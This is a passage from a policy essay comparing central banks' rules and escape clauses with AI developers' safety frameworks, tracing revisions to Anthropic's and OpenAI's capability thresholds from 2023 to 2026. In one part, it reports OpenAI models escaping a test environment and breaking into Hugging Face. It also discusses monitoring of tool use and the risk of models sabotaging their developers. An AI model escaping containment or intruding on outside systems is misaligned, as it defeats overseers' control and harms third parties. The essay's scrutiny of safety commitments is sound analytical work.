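In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, a political penalty for devaluing, chosen to make the government devalue 13.5 percent of the time, could also lead it to devalue 44.6 percent of the time, depending on what people expected. The first outcome was better than a fixed exchange rate with no escape clause, and the second was worse. Another example had three possible outcomes, and in the worst the government devalued almost every time. The problem did not arise in an example where the government had little to gain from surprising people and was fairly unwilling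 to accommodate their expectations.

Obstfeld concluded that penalizing the policymaker for overriding the rule is necessary but not enough. The right penalty depends on details of the economy that nobody knows accurately, and even the right penalty can't guarantee the good outcome.

#### Contracts and reputation

Obstfeld's lecture notes discuss two other remedies. One is a contract, proposed by the economist Carl Walsh, that cuts the central banker's pay when inflation is high. It works only if politicians can commit to paying exactly what the contract says, which moves the commitment problem to the politicians.

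The other is reputation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found that a central bank that deals with the same public year after year may restrain itself without a formal rule. The results fall between those of discretion and the ideal rule, and are closer to discretion when the bank cares less about the future. An AI developer also has to keep the trust of governments and its own staff, but it has less reason to protect its long-term reputation if it believes the next year will decide who leads the industry.

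### Two unemployment thresholds that arrived early

Central banks tested a simple public threshold after the 2008 financial crisis. They had cut interest rates almost to zero and wanted businesses and households to believe that rates would stay low. In December 2012, the US Federal Reserve said it would keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent, provided that it forecast inflation of no more than 2.5 percent and people's longer-term inflation expectations remained stable.

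The Bank of England followed in August 2013 with a threshold of 7 percent. It also promised not to reduce its holdings of the bonds it had bought to support the economy. *The MPC's Forward Guidance* (2013), a post on the economics blog Mainly Macro, noted that the British version was very similar to the American one, apart from the figure and an added exception for financial stability.

The Bank of England called the exceptions to its promise "knockouts". Under the guidance in its *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013), the promise would lapse if the committee thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be at least half a percentage point above the 2 percent target. It would also lapse if people's expectations of inflation drifted too far, or if low interest rates posed a serious threat to financial stability. The Bank's separate Financial Policy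 Committee had to judge that threat, so the people who set interest rates did not control every exception.

Unemployment fell to both thresholds much sooner than the central banks had expected.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| Latest unemployment rate when announced | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| When the bank expected to reach it | Around mid-2015 | 2016 |
| When unemployment fell below it | April 2014 | Three months to February 2014 |
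| When the bank replaced it | March 2014 | February 2014 |
| First rise in interest rates | December 2015 | November 2017 |

City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* calculated that Britain would need about 750,000 more jobs to reach the threshold. By November 2013, almost every economist in a Reuters survey expected the Bank to lower its unemployment forecast (Bank of England, *Minutes November 2013*, 2013).

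Both central banks replaced the number with a broader judgement. The Federal Reserve said it would consider a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial markets, and expected to keep rates low for a considerable time after it stopped buying bonds. Narayana Kocherlakota, a member of its committee, voted against the decision, partly because he thought the new wording weakened the credibility of the inflation target. The Bank of England said that it would consider the economy's spare capacity, which it estimated at 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP, and that any rise in rates would be gradual.

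Neither bank broke its promise, because each had promised only not to raise rates before unemployment reached the threshold. The Bank of England's *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of monetary policy* (2013) stated that breaching a knockout would not necessarily lead to an immediate rise either. The Bank's governor, Mark Carney, wrote that it would be "a prompt for the MPC [the rate-setting committee] to reconsider" its policy. Most economists in the November survey still expected the first rise within two quarters of unemployment reaching 7 percent, but it came more than three years later.

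An AI developer creates the same problem if it promises only to "review" a model that reaches a threshold. Outsiders may reasonably expect stronger safeguards, but the developer could keep its promise just by holding a meeting.

The central banks had good reasons for the change. Unemployment had fallen quickly, but wages were growing slowly and inflation was low, so the figure no longer meant what they had expected. AI developers face a similar situation when a model passes a test sooner than anyone expected and they doubt that the test still indicates danger. But when an institution replaces a number with a general judgement just as the number would start to apply, outsiders can't tell from the change alone whether it is responding to better evidence or avoiding the consequences. Outsiders could check the unemployment and wage figures behind the central banks' decision, but they usually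 can't check an AI developer's test results.

### Escape clauses in AI safety frameworks

AI safety frameworks have had escape clauses from the start. METR suggested one in its 2023 framework proposal. Anthropic's first policy, published that September, had an emergency clause, and its October 2024 revision had a broader one. OpenAI included one in its April 2025 framework. All four deal with what a careful developer may do if others are less careful.

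| Clause | Trigger | Cost of invoking it | Who verifies the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's model clause, 2023 | Less careful developers are pressing ahead, and the developer thinks it would be worse to stop | It tells its staff, its board and governments that it is invoking the clause and that its own work is no longer safe | Nobody outside the company |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | It consults governments and makes its case publicly as far as possible | Anthropic, in consultation with governments |
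| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world | It acknowledges the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and puts significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate | Nobody outside the company |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer has released or developed a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | It announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim | OpenAI, which must "rigorously confirm" the trigger |

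OpenAI must also judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A sound argument for such clauses is that one developer's safeguards prevent much less harm if criminals can already use another company's equally capable model without restriction. A developer might abandon a rule that ignored this the first time it was seriously tested, and Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026 for dropping its promise to pause. In the inflation model's terms, a rival's release is a real shock that can change the best policy. But it also increases the commercial temptation, because the developer is now losing customers. The central bank could respond to shocks and ignore its temptation because the two were separate. A developer has to separate them itself when both favour weaker safeguards.

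The triggers have also shifted from abnormal circumstances, such as a rogue state on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, to a normal feature of the market, a competitor with weaker safeguards. Anterola and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic already had different rules for models with similar cyber abilities in April 2026. If one developer released a dangerous model for anyone to download, that could permanently satisfy the 2024 and 2025 triggers for every other developer. Flood and Isard's compromise depends on a policymaker who usually follows the rule. If the exception nearly always applies, the developer effectively has discretion.

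#### Two developers with the same clause

Obstfeld's warning applies most directly to Anthropic's 2024 clause, because the clause could apply when another developer was only about to pass a threshold. Suppose two companies adopt that clause, and each hears that the other may release a powerful model without proper safeguards. Each might postpone its own expensive security work, which the other would take as confirmation. Both could end up with weak safeguards, even though each would have kept strong ones if it had trusted the other.

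OpenAI's clause is harder to trigger in this way, because the other developer must already have built or released the model. The clause also requires OpenAI to stay more protective than that developer. If every company followed this rule, two companies could not keep undercutting each other, and no company could lower its safeguards below those of the least careful one, though that company might have almost none.

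#### Making an override costly

Invoking these clauses would mostly hurt a company's reputation. METR's clause would be the hardest to dismiss, because few chief executives would want to tell their own staff and governments that the company's work is unsafe. OpenAI has to announce that it is adjusting its safeguards, which it could present as a sensible response to a competitor's recklessness. Anthropic's promise to press for regulation would have required money and effort, but the clause did not specify how much, and a company that already supported regulation would have been doing some of that work anyway.

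A delay might work better than an admission. Following Kydland and Prescott, a developer could announce that it was invoking the clause and then wait 60 days before weakening any safeguard. The wait would remove some of the commercial benefit of acting quickly and give governments and the rival time to respond. A real emergency might need a faster route, but a developer that can't wait 60 days to match a rival's weaker safeguards is probably responding to competition rather than to an emergency.

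The trigger is also difficult to verify. The Bank of England could not manipulate the unemployment figure used for its threshold, because the official statistics agency produced it. A developer that wants to use its escape clause has to assess a rival's model and safeguards from the outside, often with only a system card as evidence, and it has an interest in finding them inadequate. The developer could instead name an outside evaluator in its framework and agree to use the clause only if the evaluator confirms the trigger. The evaluator would need access to the rival's model and some knowledge of its security, which the rival may refuse to give. If the evaluator couldn't reach a conclusion, the original safeguards would stay in place.

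## How Anthropic's thresholds changed, 2023 to 2026

A developer that can rewrite its policy can get out of a commitment without an escape clause. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it may change the policy while it is testing a model. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, three of which came within two weeks of a major release or test verdict.

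### October 2024: four shortfalls and a longer interval

After a year under its first policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance. Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls on the day it published version 2.0.

| What version 1.0 called for | What Anthropic had done | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
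| Specified autonomy tasks, meant as placeholders | Used other tasks without first amending the policy | Stopped specifying tests in the policy |
| Adequate elicitation | Left basic techniques out of some tests | Began tracking such gaps |
| A sixfold safety buffer | Ran tests in one area that could not establish the buffer | Replaced the buffer with informal estimates |

The missing elicitation was the most serious shortfall, because it could have led Anthropic to wrongly rule out a dangerous capability. Some tests did not use chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, or best-of-N, which takes the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

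Doubling the interval looks like a large response to a three-day delay. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had made teams run frequent tests instead of better ones, and the extra days in the late round had gone to improving elicitation. A new model could also trigger a full assessment sooner if its effective compute had grown fourfold. But three of the four changes relaxed a requirement that Anthropic had just missed, and one of the two lessons it drew from the review was that it needed more flexibility.

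Version 2.0 also changed what would trigger stricter safeguards. The first policy automatically required them for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had originally described, did not justify ASL-3, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. The new version added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

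Outsiders know about the shortfalls only because Anthropic disclosed them in a list published with version 2.0. A company that wanted to hide such shortfalls could have left the list out.

### May 2025: insiders and Claude Opus 4

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from the standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. On 14 May, in version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the standard's protection by excluding all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

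Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for it, because the tests described earlier could not rule out that the model needed it. Anthropic had set this default for unclear results in advance. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

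But Anthropic had also made the required safeguards easier to provide just before it needed them. It is unknown whether the company would have met the old standard. If it had not, it would have had to reduce the risk in some other way until it did.

Anthropic explained the change by saying that ASL-3 was mainly meant to keep large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal a model. This is only partly convincing, since one employee who stole and published the weights would give everyone an unguarded copy.

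ASL-3's safeguards against misuse included classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic later disclosed that it had left them off for some contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In an account carried by Webull, Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse.

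### February 2026: ruling out AI R&D-4

Version 2.2 had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

Anthropic could rule out both thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. Once a model could do such tasks, the company had to test for the thresholds directly.

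By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, the automated tests had saturated and Anthropic relied on a survey of its own staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4. It admitted that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

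Anthropic's staff are well placed to judge whether a model could replace a junior colleague, since they work with both. But they also work for the company that wants to release the model, and many of them helped build it. A survey of staff therefore needs a pass criterion too, such as how many respondents must think the model could do the job before the result counts as a warning.

Under the default that Anthropic had applied to Opus 4, serious doubt about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold should have counted as crossing it. Anthropic did not invoke the default, but the disputed verdict made little practical difference because the company did much of what crossing would have required. It already had the required ASL-3 security. The other requirement was a written case identifying the main risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced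 them. Anthropic had promised a similar document, a sabotage risk report, for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 with the model's announcement.

### Version 3.0

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. The remaining AI research threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This is much closer to the old AI R&D-5. Anthropic no longer had to show that its model was below AI R&D-4, which it had found hard to do.

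Anthropic addressed the concern behind AI R&D-4 with a new threshold, for AI systems with enough access and ability that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. For these, it promised to describe its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining risk in regular Risk Reports. This threshold is easier to reach than AI R&D-4, because sabotage only has to be plausible. But Anthropic promised to report on the risk, whereas the old policy had required it to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

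The larger change was in what Anthropic would do about any threshold. Version 2.2 still implied the pause that the first policy had promised. Version 3.0 separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations. For example, Anthropic had expected to need ASL-4, one level above ASL-3, for novel weapons. It now planned protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses, and recommended that the industry go further.

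Anthropic still promised to delay a model in two situations, both limited to models that had reached the AI research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

Neither obligation would apply if even one careless rival had a comparable model. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

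#### The dispute over the change

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had written the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 piece on if-then commitments, defended the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself. He argued that thresholds with drastic consequences distort risk assessment, because staff have a strong reason to conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if crossing it would force their company to stop work. He said they can be more honest about the danger when the consequences are milder. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

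Anthropic's record supports part of this argument. The company took the cautious view of Opus 4 when it could readily meet the required safeguards. But crossing AI R&D-4 would also have required little of the company, and Anthropic still declined to treat doubt about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it as a crossing. The thresholds with demanding requirements were those that called for ASL-4, and Anthropic had not reported any model reaching them. The argument is therefore mostly a prediction about pressure that would have come later. It is plausible, but a company that expects pressure to distort its judgement could also let someone else decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, while keeping the requirements that a crossing triggers.

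Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise other people had relied on. Anthropic had encouraged that reliance. In version 2.2, it offered the policy as a prototype for other companies and a possible guide for regulators, and said it helped meet the voluntary commitments Anthropic had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. An employee who had joined because of the implied pause, or an official who had put off regulation because of it, could not undo that choice in February 2026. This is similar to Kydland and Prescott's patent example, in which the government breaks its promise after the inventor has done the work.

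The right to revise the policy is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but a weaker one to the complaint about reliance, because others can't plan much around a commitment that a company can drop when it becomes burdensome. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was irrevocably binding itself to its commitments.

GovAI narrowly favored the change. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow in practice, and it valued the new Risk Reports, though they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It worried most that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Whether the update did more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how its rivals reacted.

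People still disagree about whether the change gave up a real protection, which depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause. If it would have abandoned the promise under pressure, the change mostly made public something that was already true. Nobody can now find out, because the company withdrew the promise before a model triggered it.

### April to July 2026: four more revisions

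Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in just over three months. Two revisions changed the AI research threshold and one changed the threshold for novel weapons. The other, version 3.2 on 29 April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

#### AI research

| Version | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
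| 3.1, 2 April | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost; or progress is twice as fast as expected without significant AI help, plausibly because of automation |
| 3.4, 8 July | The same, except that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace seen without significant AI help, and further acceleration must seem likely |

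Anthropic made the April change after readers pointed out that the original definition could refer either to faster progress, which Anthropic had meant, or to more productive researchers. On its website, Anthropic called the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance. In the policy's change log, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition.

One of those changes replaced the baseline, the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, with the pace Anthropic would expect today without AI's help. The earlier pace is hard to measure, but it did occur, while the new baseline is Anthropic's own estimate of something that didn't happen. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also let the company count a doubling that it only expected, which allows it to act before the evidence is complete.

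The July change made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains doubling with an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. Progress at double the rate would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would grow 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In a hypothetical case, ninefold growth was the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, but growth without AI would since have slowed to fourfold a year. The threshold would then be 4 × 4, or 16-fold, growth under version 3.1 and 81-fold growth under version 3.4. A company growing 20-fold a year would be over the old threshold but far below the new one.

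Wanting to detect only runaway acceleration is a sensible reason for Anthropic's change. But in the invented case, AI would be responsible for most of the company's progress, which is worth knowing even if the overall pace looks ordinary.

Each revision came while Anthropic had a new model to assess. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, five days after version 3.1. The card describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, so staff had almost certainly seen strong results before version 3.1 changed the wording. By 15 July, a week after version 3.4, Anthropic had Mythos 5 and a more capable, internal-only system it called Model 2.

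Both of Anthropic's promises to delay a model depend on the definition of dramatic acceleration, and so does the requirement to have an outside reviewer examine any heavily redacted Risk Report. When Anthropic made that definition harder to meet, it also postponed when these obligations would begin.

#### Novel weapons

| | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 | From version 3.3, 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" threat actors, such as an expert-backed team with moderate resources | Substitute for scarce expertise that a team would otherwise have to recruit from a few world-leading specialists |
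| Potential harm | "Far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic loosened the threshold so that a model reaches it only if it could replace a team's most valuable member, where significant help to the team was previously enough. The threshold also became stricter in one respect, because it now includes weapons that are not far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to track the threat more closely.

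But the more precise wording leaves out other ways AI could help. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted the loss of scarce expertise as a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. For example, a model that let an expert team work five times as fast might be very dangerous without replacing anybody.

Mythos 5 was finished by mid-July, so Anthropic may already have been testing it when it changed this threshold in May.

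### How the August Risk Report applied the thresholds

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assesses the company's models as they stood on 15 July. It opens by listing the changes to both thresholds since the previous report.

Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the AI research threshold by either route. To judge whether they could replace its researchers, it used CoBench, in which a model has to find the underlying causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought a score of about 85 percent would mean a model could fully replace its research staff.

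| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

A numerical mark is better than a staff survey. But Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, so the 85 percent mark applies only to the remaining problems, and the scores understate how much of the original work the models could do. If Anthropic filtered the set again after each new model, scores could stay below 85 percent while the models took over more of the job.

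On the pace of progress, Anthropic estimated that AI had accelerated its work by less than a factor of two. It attributed the speedup in 2025 mainly to other causes, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. According to a METR calculation quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), figures in the unredacted report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold.

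The new wording may have determined Anthropic's conclusion on weapons. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accepted that its models might provide significant uplift, but concluded that they did not meet the revised threshold for novel weapons. Until May, the test was whether a model could "significantly help." The models might still not have crossed the old threshold, because it also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but Anthropic could not have ruled it out on the grounds that the models gave too little help.

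Crossing the threshold would have had fairly modest consequences. Anthropic had planned to respond by extending its ASL-3 protections to more uses, identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon and advising policymakers on detecting them. It could do all of this without finding that a model had crossed the threshold.

In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from very low to low. It also disclosed the contractors' missing classifiers. Karnofsky expected this kind of admission from a company that no longer had to stop work if it found a problem, though these admissions cannot show that Anthropic would not have made them under the old policy.

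### November 2026: a threshold met by forecast

Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its public share offering, that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner compared this version of the passage with two earlier ones. On 26 October, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened.

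The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had stated that the model itself did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the version adopted in April counts a doubling that the company expects. If it counted only a doubling already observed, Anthropic might have had to wait until the acceleration was visible in its benchmark scores, months after the research that caused it.

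Outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much it expected progress to speed up, and it withheld some of its forecasts because publishing them might help competitors. A developer could also use such a forecast to conclude that it hasn't crossed its threshold.

### Timing and motive

Anthropic made each of these changes late enough that the people who approved it could have known the results and which wording would be more convenient. It narrowed the security standard eight days before having to meet it, and replaced AI R&D-4 two weeks after struggling to rule it out. It redefined the AI research threshold five days before describing the most capable model it had built, then made that threshold harder to reach five weeks before publishing a report that applied it.

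The timing of these revisions doesn't show that Anthropic made them for convenience. Anthropic releases models so often that almost any revision will fall close to a release. Staff also tend to discover that a definition is ambiguous when they try to apply it during testing. An honest company could therefore revise its policy at the same times as a self-serving one. Motivated reasoning makes the two even harder to distinguish, because people can sincerely believe in a revision that suits them.

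The direction of the changes is better evidence than their dates, but that evidence is mixed. Anthropic strengthened outside review and lowered the amount of harm needed for a novel weapon to count. Its November announcement is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had redefined the AI research threshold to avoid ever having to admit crossing it. But when a change affected a finding Anthropic was about to make or a safeguard it was about to need, the change usually made the company's position easier.

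thezvi does not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and thinks its decisions about what to release have been good so far. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous but hasn't technically crossed. His objection is that a commitment is supposed to hold even when the company has come to think it is mistaken, and that a company should need much stronger grounds for a change when a decision is pending.

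Anthropic has accepted a version of this principle for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of safety projects it introduced with version 3.0. It promised to try not to make the roadmap's goals less ambitious simply because it could not achieve them, but it made no similar promise about its capability thresholds.

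## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied their thresholds

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which no model had yet triggered. OpenAI retained a similar promise in its Preparedness Framework, and in August 2026 it had a model that might trigger that promise. By then OpenAI had rewritten the framework once and argued in public about what one of its requirements meant.

### April 2025: fewer levels and no persuasion category

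In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and autonomy. Each model got one rating before safeguards and another after them. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or lower.

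In April 2025 OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no part in carrying out the policy. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, which allowed the release only of models rated Medium or below after safeguards were applied. A limit remained, because a High model still needed safeguards before release. The larger change was in how OpenAI would judge those safeguards. In 2023 it had planned to rerun the dangerous-capability evaluations on the safeguarded model and see whether the rating fell. It now called that approach flawed and said it would instead judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The old method had a serious weakness, since a model that refuses during a test may comply once someone finds a jailbreak. But it produced a rating that people could compare with a limit, whereas the new standard depends on the judgement of OpenAI's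 leaders.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would now track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would address the risk through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

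No model had failed the persuasion test, so OpenAI did not drop the category to release a blocked model. However, it had rated GPT-4.5, released two months earlier, Medium for persuasion and weapons and Low for the other two categories. A model rated one level higher for persuasion could not have been released until safeguards lowered its rating. OpenAI's stated reason is coherent, because election manipulation fits poorly into a policy about mass casualties and enormous economic damage. Still, OpenAI wrote the five criteria in the same revision in which it used them to drop the category.

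Other thresholds moved in both directions.

| Critical threshold | 2023 | 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects" | The same in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Easier to reach |
| Biology and chemistry | Included helping anyone make a known weapon | Only highly dangerous new threats, or fully automated production | Harder to reach |
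| AI research | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a twofold efficiency gain | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Harder to reach |
| Surviving and copying itself without help | Critical | A topic for research, with no threshold | Removed |

The cybersecurity change later mattered most. Under the 2023 wording, a model that broke one browser and one operating system would have fallen far short of "all software projects", although it could still have met the threshold through the second route, novel attacks on hardened targets.

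OpenAI loosened some of its testing commitments too. In 2023 it promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, and to have independent third parties audit its evaluations. Under the 2025 version, outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks it warrants deeper study and such testing is "available and feasible".

One addition, "indicative thresholds" for OpenAI's automated tests, came close to a preregistered pass criterion. OpenAI would choose these scores beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can clear a model that stays below them. If a model exceeds them, the group can declare the capability threshold crossed or ask for more research. The group may also weigh all the other evidence, so the scores alone don't determine its decision.

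### February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed requirement

OpenAI began preparing for its first High rating in cybersecurity before any of its models had received one. Between August and November 2025, its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises with a hidden string to find, rose from 27 to 76 percent. That December, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it would plan as though every new model could reach High. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model it treated as High.

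A dispute followed over which safeguards the rating required. For a model rated High for cyber capability, OpenAI had listed strong security, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the misalignment safeguards were missing and that OpenAI had therefore broken a California law requiring developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction), and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it.

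The text partly supports OpenAI. According to its description of the risk, a High cyber model could defeat the company's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to do that. But the phrase appears only in that description, not as a condition in the list of required safeguards beside it.

An appendix makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. It lists a lack of autonomy as one of several claims the company can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment, and calls for capability tests to support the claim. If the appendix is read this way, a model without autonomy can meet the requirement fairly easily, but OpenAI still has to show that the model lacks autonomy. OpenAI had also classed long-range autonomy as a research topic that was still maturing, so it was basing an exemption on a capability for which it had no settled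 threshold.

OpenAI could have prevented the dispute by stating the condition alongside the safeguard. Outsiders learned how the company interpreted the requirement only after a model had triggered it, and that interpretation was less demanding than the alternative.

### August 2026: what OpenAI paused for Astra

If a model reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the framework called for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had not done so by August 2026, and the appendix on safeguards still covered only the High level.

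| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models escape a test environment and break into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| After the incident | OpenAI pauses some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | It announces that it can't rule out Critical for Astra, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security rules |
| 18 August | It discloses the two-week pause, says its largest planned training run is on hold, and announces a revision of the framework |
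| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's two-week training pause is its best known, but it is weak evidence of the threshold's effect. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked the pause to the framework's commitment and described it as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns. However, OpenAI explained in September that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. In August, the company had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both statements can be true, because OpenAI was responding to two events at once.

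The changes of 7 August are better evidence. OpenAI required isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of Astra's weights, and stopped internal Astra work that didn't meet these requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company already monitored training and evaluations in which its most capable models used tools, and after the Astra finding it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of that used by the activity it monitored.

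Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it.

#### Whether development halted

On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, but OpenAI let training and evaluations continue where they met the new requirements. It also ran smaller training jobs to study the model's behaviour. Safety and alignment work was the first to move into the secure environments.

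The 2023 framework would clearly have allowed much of this, because it exempted "safety-enhancing development" from OpenAI's limit. The 2025 instruction to halt has no such exemption. OpenAI's best defence is that the halt applied only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it had specified some by 7 August. If so, the company could end the halt for any piece of work by deciding that its new safeguards were adequate.

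The published accounts describe OpenAI's safeguards in detail but give no date on which they became a Critical standard, so it is difficult to say when they were complete. OpenAI began defining stronger security requirements after the Hugging Face incident, added more on 7 August, and was still adapting its systems on 18 August. By the release, it had added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. OpenAI was therefore writing the standard while deciding which Astra work could continue.

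### How OpenAI reached the Critical verdict

After only a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical. The evidence it published in September shows how it strengthened that early judgement and how much discretion it had to reach a different one.

#### Replacing a contaminated benchmark

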